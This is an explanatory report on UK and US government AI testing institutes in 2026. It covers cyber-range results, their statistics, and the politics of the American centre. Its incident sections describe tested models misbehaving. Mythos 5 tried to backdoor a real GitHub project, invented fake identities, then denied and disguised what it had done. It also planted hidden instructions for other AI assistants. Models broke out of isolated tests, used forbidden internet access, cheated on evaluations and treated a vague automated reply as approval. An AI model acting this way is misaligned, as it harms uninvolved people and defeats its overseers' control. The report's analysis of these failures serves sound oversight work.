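The eight-month doubling time is out of date. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, that the pace had increased, and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trends. The report's finding that models still struggled with long attacks on simulated networks held only until April.

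Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have moved closer to the frontier in hacking. AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025. In July 2026 it found two recent ones 4 to 7 months behind. AISI cautioned that the smaller gap did not show whether open-weight models would match the larger jumps of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The time an expert needs to break a model's safeguards has also become a weaker measure of their strength, because software can now search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

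### The Last Ones

Separate hacking puzzles can't show whether a model could carry out a whole attack. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI began by adapting public competition problems but found them too simple and unrealistic, with little of the monitoring that real attackers face. It therefore started to build its own cyber ranges, where a model has to combine many skills and keep track of what it has learned.

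The Last Ones is a range with a chain of 32 steps that AISI's designers planted in a small, weakly defended network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, says no publicly released model had done so before April 2026. That month Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step ranges. AISI therefore believed the recent gains were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

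### How much ten attempts can show

A model that succeeds in 45% of attempts over the long run could easily get 3 out of 10 one week and 6 out of 10 the next, so a rise from 3 successes to 6 may be due to chance rather than a doubling of ability.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain such a result is. For small numbers of attempts, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the 95% interval is

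(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

For 3 of 10, *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 10. The midpoint of the interval is 0.356 and the margin on each side is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%. These intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so the same underlying success rate could plausibly have produced both results.

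Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, so it helps to compare the results directly. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, chance would divide those successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The newer version may well be better, but these two results alone don't establish it.

AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. Money shouldn't be the main obstacle. At the typical price of a successful GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy, AISI's harder range, 42 runs would cost about $18,000, which is small compared with AISI's budget. Time with an unreleased model is scarcer, but AISI can get more out of it by running attempts side by side and recording how many of the 32 steps each one completed. Testers learn more from knowing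 that an attempt failed at step 30 than from knowing only that it failed. AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running only where the estimate is still uncertain.

### Zero Energy

Help Net Security reported that AISI built Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The simulated company has separate corporate, management and research networks, with encrypted internal traffic and software that automatically looks for attacks. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberate way in. AISI gave the models no hints, and a model had to recover a particular administrator's credential to prove that it controlled the research network.

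In the tests whose results it published on 1 December 2026, AISI gave each Astra model 12 runs. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
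| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The statistics here are much more favourable than on The Last Ones. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 76%, by the Wilson method, so the model may still fail sometimes. But the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is very unlikely to be luck. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, a split this clean between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would occur by chance about once in 455 times if the two models were equally able.

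The range had taken five months to build, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported that AISI had planned to use the test for several months. Models advanced faster than AISI had forecast, even though it had been raising its forecasts of hacking ability throughout the year.

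AISI also noted that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on any earlier range. It took this as support for OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, a threshold OpenAI had set in its safety rules.

### Safeguards, defenders and computing budgets

AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards off. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter protections, with extra checks on anyone who wanted wider access. This is a fair point about ordinary customers, because an attacker using the public product would have to bypass the safeguards and keep them from interrupting many hours of work. That is probably harder than extracting one forbidden answer.

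But the result will matter more as such abilities spread. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models may have comparable hacking abilities in 2027. Anyone who downloads such a model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and turn off any outside filter. The test with safeguards off will then be a good measure of the abilities available to an attacker.

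The absence of human defenders is a bigger problem for interpreting the results. Zero Energy's protection was all automatic. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a competent security team many chances to notice something, but the test did not establish whether it would have. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine's readers that the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

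Several other features made the range easier or harder to attack than a real company's network. One built-in Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, the systems lacked the latest updates, and the router fault gave the models a head start. But the network had none of the neglected old equipment or careless users that help real attackers, and Haigh thought it might be more secure than many networks now in use. The result is therefore weak evidence about a well-staffed bank, but much stronger evidence about an organisation that does not monitor its alarms overnight.

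A model's computing budget can decide whether it passes. In the 2024 joint tests, CAISI stopped each attempt at a public hacking challenge after 100 messages. o1 was still solving new problems late in its allowance, after the other models had levelled off. AISI measures budgets in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and allowed 2.5 million per attempt for one experiment in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range used 73.1 million, and even its fastest probably used over 20 million, judging by the cost. Under the earlier 2.5 million limit, AISI would very likely have recorded twelve failures and concluded that the model could not complete the range.

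Budgets also distort comparisons over time. AISI reported in 2026 that raising them changes how capable models look, how hard a task they can solve and how fast frontier models seem to improve. If testers keep a low limit for years, they may miss progress that appears only in long runs. If they raise it with every generation, some of the apparent progress comes from the extra spending. Testers should report success at several budgets, so that readers can see what an attacker could do with $50 and with $5,000. A single limit suits a quick check before a launch, but a model's failure under it shouldn't be taken as reassurance, because the model might succeed with a larger budget.

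AISI didn't measure how much GPT-6.2 Astra would help a human attacker, which may be the more common danger for some time.

### Tests that models outgrow

Success rates stop distinguishing between models once every model passes a test. Both Astra models have a perfect score on Zero Energy, although the newer one took about a third of the time and cost less than half as much.

Testers can delay this by including tasks with a wide range of difficulty. Irregular, a private company that evaluates models, did this with a set of hacking tasks on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top group, labelled "elite". These scores are more informative than those from Zero Energy, where Sol got nothing and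 Astra got everything. Both models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, which shows how difficult it is to judge how hard a task will be for a machine.

Questions can also become less useful if they appear in a model's training data, because the model may have memorized the answers. That is partly why 32 of AISI's 47 hacking tasks in the joint tests were private. But private tests cost more to make, and outsiders can't check them.

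Models may also pass a test without using the skill it is meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its hacking evaluations. (AISI tests separately, in other simulations, whether a model attacks targets outside its instructions.) Cheating is especially hard to define on a range like Zero Energy, which has no planned solution to compare against. Testers have to read the records closely to decide whether the model overcame the defences or exploited a mistake in the simulation. The faulty starting position was one such mistake, and it affected a result that AISI had spent months preparing to measure.

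For the next version, AISI plans to isolate the networks better and to run the test from two starting points, one outside the company and one inside. That should show whether the models can break in as well as what they can do afterwards. But if a new range takes another five months to build, the models it was meant for may again be out before it is ready. AISI would do better to design ranges that it can make harder in stages, by adding defenders or allowing less time, without rebuilding them.

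## When a government test reached the live internet: the July 2026 incident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI models that AISI was testing acted against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, and had set seven models challenges on both, such as finding protected data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 122 runs. Of these, 43 used Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

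### What the models did

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means getting harmful code into software that other people install. After failing to solve the range as intended, it looked online for anything connected with the exercise. It mistook two software developers for targets because of coincidental matches with names used in the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent wrongly expected a computer inside the range to install one developer's program automatically, so it submitted harmful code to the project on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, and invented people to vouch for the code. It also sent the developers messages and files under false names.

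The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that this episode lasted 34 hours. When a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, disguised what it had done and tried again. The project's maintainer refused the change, which could otherwise have compromised anyone who later downloaded the program.

Mythos 5 agents also planted hidden instructions meant for other people's AI coding assistants. One agent left login details and offers of collaboration in public, which later agents working on the same challenge found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside internet services and put attack tools online, though its attack failed. OpenAI said both of its model's actions were internet use that the main instructions prohibited, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic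 и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*. AISI says it had not specifically told the agent behind the main attack to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These figures may not be a fair comparison of the two models because, as The Hacker News points out, AISI has not shown that it tested them under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents built on what others had left behind.

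### How AISI found out and whom it told

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, a service that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and found the code it had submitted. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had nothing built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

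Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. The public learned of the incident a week after its discovery. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment made for suspicious files.

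Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises AISI's 35-page technical report as "admirably thorough" and compares it favourably with OpenAI's account of a similar incident. It also asks why AISI ran this test without better monitoring only four days after OpenAI disclosed that incident. AISI also had warnings from its own research. In April, according to an AISI summary, an agent in one of its closed environments had worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator.

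### Whether the model knew its targets were real

The records of Mythos 5's reasoning are mixed on whether it believed its actions affected the real world. According to Obsolete, the model ruled out one method early on because it would cause real-world harm, then went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation. It eventually concluded, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," and carried on. But it also appears to have decided that the two developers were part of the exercise.

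AISI investigated further and published its findings on 23 October. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the method. Staff gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model would agree that an attack would do harm and then attack anyway, or it would wrongly conclude that the target was simulated, though it never mistook a simulated target for a real one.

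If an honest mistake about the setting had caused the attacks, correcting it should have made them rarer. AISI instead saw evidence of "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue its task. The experiment can't settle which explanation is right, because the model may have suspected that the edited summary was itself a test. But under either explanation, a model that attacks regardless of what it is told about its targets is unsafe to connect to the internet.

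Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This suggests that models differ a great deal in how they respond to the same situation. The replays started after the model had already run into difficulty, so the 83% figure doesn't mean that a fresh run would usually end in an attack. Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

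### Realism and the risk to outsiders

AISI allowed internet access because human attackers have it, and because a model that can't look things up or download tools may seem less dangerous than it is. But a capable model with internet access and no filters can reach people who never agreed to take part. AISI said these settings had been common practice and that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It conceded that it had not revisited this judgement quickly enough.

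The difficulty of the task made matters worse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and transgressive solutions. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents also went beyond the task when they had everything they needed to complete it.

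Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte*, which discusses an article by Ava Callegari, favours testing in stages. Testers would start with simulated networks and copies of real services, then allow connections to authorised destinations holding decoy data. They would permit contact with outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of allowed destinations and human approval.

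Staged testing would probably lose less realism than it seems. AISI had granted internet access so that agents could download tools, and testers can often supply those in advance. Mathur reports that AISI ran its December tests on Zero Energy with the internet off, and two models still solved its hardest range. A closed network rules out some experiments, such as measuring whether a model can deceive real strangers, but a government should not run those on people who haven't agreed to them.

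### What AISI changed by October

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and promised three changes before it would resume them. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, it said it had made all three with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC):

- **Internet access.** AISI had promised detailed controls over what an agent on a cyber range can connect to. Staff must now justify giving a test internet access, which had been the default on the ranges.
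- **Monitoring.** AISI had promised a system that watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Design.** Staff were to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to limit in advance what it could reach. They were also to check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

The change in monitoring addresses the NCSC's main concern. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had said in August that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

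AISI described this as the first phase of its work, and was ready to resume most of its evaluations. By August it had scanned about 40,000 records of past evaluations for similar behaviour, and it also planned an independent review with METR. Some of the remaining problems are beyond any one institute's control. AISI warned in September that closed environments and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

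The new checks did not eliminate mistakes. Zero Energy's faulty starting position, reported in December, was another configuration error. Because the internet was off, it affected only how the results could be interpreted.

### The same behaviour in full simulation

On 28 September AISI published a behaviour evaluation of whether newer models would also attack outsiders unasked. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with the cyber classifiers off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model worked in a closed environment without internet access and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. This put it in much the same position as Mythos 5 in July. The software projects and websites it could find were simulated, so AISI could let an attack finish and see whether it worked.

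GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra deceived developers with false identities, which it also used to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI narrowed the instructions to a list of permitted targets, all of them local, Astra still sometimes completed an attack on the simulated internet, so clearer instructions are not a substitute for technical limits on what a model can reach.

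Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The 29.2% figure therefore depends partly on that reply, and a person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. But a model that treats a vague answer as consent is dangerous when people leave it to work alone for hours, as they increasingly do with agents.

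OpenAI said its own alignment evaluations showed that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI was describing an overall tendency, while AISI had built a situation around a known failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised on 9 September, cautions that the absence of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable in every setting.

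AISI called simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. A model that detects signs of a simulation may behave better because it treats the task as a graded test, or worse because it treats the harm as unreal. The measured rate could be too low or too high, and more runs would not correct the error. AISI concluded only that it was "possible" that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. The July incident makes this more credible, because Mythos 5 attempted them on the real internet. Past incidents can't help testers anticipate failures that no model has yet shown. AISI called how to anticipate those failures an urgent and open technical question.

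### Similar incidents at the developers

AISI's agents used a connection they had been given, and none tried to escape the closed environment. In the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, by contrast, its models broke out of an isolated internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get information that would help them with the test. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

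At Anthropic, the cause was a configuration error. The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents. According to its instructions, there was no internet access, but the test machines were connected without Anthropic's knowledge. Anthropic later explained that in August it had found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* names Irregular, the private evaluator, as the outside tester in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

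These cases show that a policy against internet access isn't enough, because a connection may exist by mistake or a model may make one. Testers also can't count on victims to complain. Two of the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

Anthropic resumed outside testing on 31 August with new conditions. Anyone testing its models with reduced cyber safeguards must use isolated systems with no internet access by default, check their security beforehand and monitor the model throughout, as Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. Testers must also establish whether a task is impossible. On their face, these conditions cover AISI, so a company is now setting safety rules for a government tester. The rules are sensible, but a developer could use such conditions to restrict a test it dislikes. Standards agreed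 between institutes, developers and independent evaluators would be better, and OpenAI said in August that it would hold meetings with all three groups.

### Who is responsible when a state's test harms someone

In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face break-in to an aircraft on a test flight falling on "people who weren't even passengers". The two developers in AISI's incident also had not agreed to take part, and the project was safe only because people outside AISI noticed what was happening.

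AISI bears the main responsibility for exposing them, because it chose the connection, the filters and the monitoring. It has accepted that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. It was also wrong to assume that alignment training made an explicit ban on deceiving people unnecessary. Anthropic is responsible for a model that deceived people without being told to, but it had supplied the model for testing, and one purpose of testing is to find such faults.

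A government tester also has a conflict of interest after an accident. AISI investigated its own conduct and decided what to publish. It did this openly, but a less candid institute might have said nothing, and the people affected might never have found out. An independent review helps, as long as the institute can't limit its scope or suppress its findings.

Nobody has had to settle who would pay for serious damage, since AISI found none. It would be fair for the government to compensate outsiders promptly and argue with the developer about its share afterwards, because a maintainer of free software can't be expected to work out whether a faulty instruction or a badly trained model caused the loss. Testers should also record which configuration each run used, as SC Media's column proposes for commercial contracts, so that they can trace the people affected when an error comes to light months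 later. The law on reporting AI incidents that Narayan proposed in October could impose these duties, if ministers are willing to apply it to the government's own tests.

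## The American testing centre and its changes of name, mission and leadership

The American government's testing office opened in November 2023, the same month as AISI. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Like AISI, it can test unreleased models only if the developers agree. It has much less money than AISI. In June 2026 the White House told it to stop publishing its results.

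### A testing institute inside a standards agency

The institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate industry. NIST began in 1901 as a federal laboratory for physical science, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, and it has admirers in both parties.

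Biden's order had given NIST several jobs that passed to the institute, including writing guidance on red-teaming and on watermarking AI-generated content. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* describes the team in April 2024, with Elizabeth Kelly as director and Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, as the new head of AI safety. The institute had a consortium of more than 200 universities, unions, non-profits and other organisations to help with its guidelines.

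In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. By that autumn it and AISI were jointly testing unreleased models from both companies.

The institute convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists from across the government, because a standards agency doesn't have its own experts on biological weapons or foreign hackers. The specialists can take part in evaluations and give regular feedback. Without such a group, each agency would have to negotiate with the developers separately, and few agencies have anyone who knows how to test a language model.

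All this rested on an executive order and voluntary agreements. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's within a week of returning to office in January 2025.

### What changed when "safety" left the name

The institute survived the revocation, but its future was in doubt for some months. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) warned that layoffs might end it because most of its staff were still on probation. It was also absent from that month's AI summit in Paris. In May, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), the administration planned a name that kept the word "safety", and an early draft of the announcement left the institute's duties largely unchanged.

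On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a new name for the AI Safety Institute that dropped the word "safety". He said that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. The complaint was odd, because the institute's guidelines and agreements had always been voluntary.

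The new mission kept most of the testing. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists CAISI's main tasks, including voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary security standards, and unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons remained the priorities. CAISI also stayed within NIST, and Christiano was still head of AI safety a year later.

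The clearest additions concerned other countries. The Commerce Department told CAISI to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, and CAISI has since evaluated Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. The department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

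CAISI's task of promoting American technology conflicts with its testing role. A foreign government reading a CAISI report on an American model has to take that conflict into account. CAISI can still measure honestly, but it needs to publish its methods in enough detail for sceptics to check them.

Lutnick presented the American institute's change of name as a break with the previous government. Britain had renamed its own institute four months earlier and presented the change as continuity. In practice, the American office also continued much of its earlier work.

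### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI was not among the large developers that signed up in 2024 to help the institute with its guidelines. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quoted a spokesperson as saying that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs [memoranda of understanding]".

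NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the terms in general language. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do other research with the companies. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where specialists can use secret knowledge of weapons or attack methods. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", whereas NIST said only that the agreements allow it.

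CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It did not say how many took place before release and how many after. The total can't be compared directly with AISI's count of more than 30 models, since an institute may evaluate the same model several times.

NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing time, no test result that would delay a launch and no commitment to publish. It describes the agreements as encouraging "voluntary product improvements", so a company that learns of a serious flaw can decide for itself whether to fix it before release. Developers that have not signed an agreement have no duty to submit their models. The software trade group BSA welcomed the agreements and called CAISI the "right institutional home" for this work. Its members benefit from expert help with security and have little to fear from a tester that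 cannot stop a launch.

Later in May the department took the announcement about the three companies off its website. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. The agreements apparently survived, because CAISI was still working with Microsoft and xAI in July.

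### Two directors gone by July

CAISI's leadership was already unsettled when it signed those agreements. In April 2026 the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, but the White House asked him to resign after four days. According to the Washington Post, as summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House did so because it had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding.

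The dismissal looks much more like a response to the quarrel with Anthropic than an effort to protect the tests from a conflict of interest. The director had recently worked for one of the companies under test, which could have created such a conflict, but the usual remedy is to keep him out of decisions about his former employer. The administration also seems not to have applied a general rule, since Christiano, who had once worked for OpenAI, kept his job. Excluding everyone who has worked for a frontier developer would rule out many of the people who know how to test these models.

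Chris Fall took over later that month. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He resigned after three months. The department gave no reason when it confirmed his departure on 20 July, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reports that, according to an official, everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary.

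If that is right, Fall's exit is weaker evidence of a dispute than the timing might suggest, but it left the centre without a permanent director while the administration was rewriting its policy on frontier models. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head. He was reportedly already assessing candidates for the permanent job. In early November he still held both posts.

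### The end of public reports

In early June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented Trump's new executive order. The order put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge of a classified process for testing cyber capabilities. According to the reprinted Wall Street Journal article, some officials resented this because they thought CAISI was already doing the work. CAISI continued to test models and share results within the government.

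There are reasons to keep some results secret. A public report that one model is far better than the rest at breaking into networks could help criminals choose their tools, and a classified threshold would be easier to guess if another office published scores for the same models. But the halt applied to CAISI's model assessments in general, and the case for secrecy is much weaker for some of them. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, for instance, covered models that anyone could already download and were meant to warn potential users about weak security.

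Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited those reports as an example when he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In his letter of 26 June (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*), he also argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests. He wanted the National Security Agency to work alongside CAISI. His position seems right, since the government could classify the dangerous details of an evaluation and still publish its method, its main result and the version of the model.

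Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026, dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, though Budd had written to the White House in June. The centre had still not resumed publication. Getting answers from its parent, the Commerce Department, may be difficult. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) gives the department a deadline of 6 November. Her complaint covers the whole department and does not name the testing centre.

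The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the Trump administration's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

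CAISI has never set binding standards. It has now also stopped sharing its data, so the public can't tell whether its tests are good, whether companies fix the problems found, or whether officials take the results into account. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles, share the data with the public and set national standards.

### A small budget and little influence

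Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, puts AISI's funding at "almost six times" CAISI's. The two comparisons are roughly consistent, because Transformer counts about $15 million for the year, including half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. An office can use a temporary loan to buy equipment or pay for a project, but can't easily use one to offer permanent jobs. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

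A lack of money only partly explains CAISI's weak position. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer found that CAISI was only marginally involved in these decisions, although it is part of the department that imposed the controls. It had apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and Fall had received a briefing on its capabilities. Political advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the president had the most influence.

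Transformer also points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their recent models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This does not necessarily mean that CAISI's testing is worse. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies could not describe because the tests were classified, or it may have spent its time measuring abilities rather than attacking safeguards. But if it did find important problems, the halt on publication prevents it from getting credit for them, which makes it harder to ask Congress for more money.

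### The third name and the move towards the White House

In September 2026 Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and government offices followed. *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST overview page revised on 30 September 2026, now describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts", though the description of its banner picture still refers to AI. The centre's third name, CAISSI, uses the same term. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people, but nothing in the new name shows that the centre now restricts itself to such systems.

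On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article does not identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so it is unclear whether the new force is involved.

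Some people welcome the move because it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a decent argument, because over the summer CAISI had good technical staff and tested the relevant models, but others made the decisions. A tester who can brief the president's advisers directly is more likely to affect a decision than one whose findings must first pass through NIST and the Commerce Department. Britain also shows that testers can be close to political leaders and still publish. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI.

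Critics fear that the White House will politicise technical judgements on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that it could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge presents model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

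The critics have the better case so far. The White House had already stopped the centre's reports and removed a director because of his former employer, and by early November the closer relationship had produced neither a permanent director nor any announced increase in funding. The arrangement is also informal, which gives the White House influence over the work while the Commerce Department remains officially responsible for it. With a formal transfer, Congress would at least know who supervises the testers and whom to question when a report changes.

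### Is a standards agency the right home?

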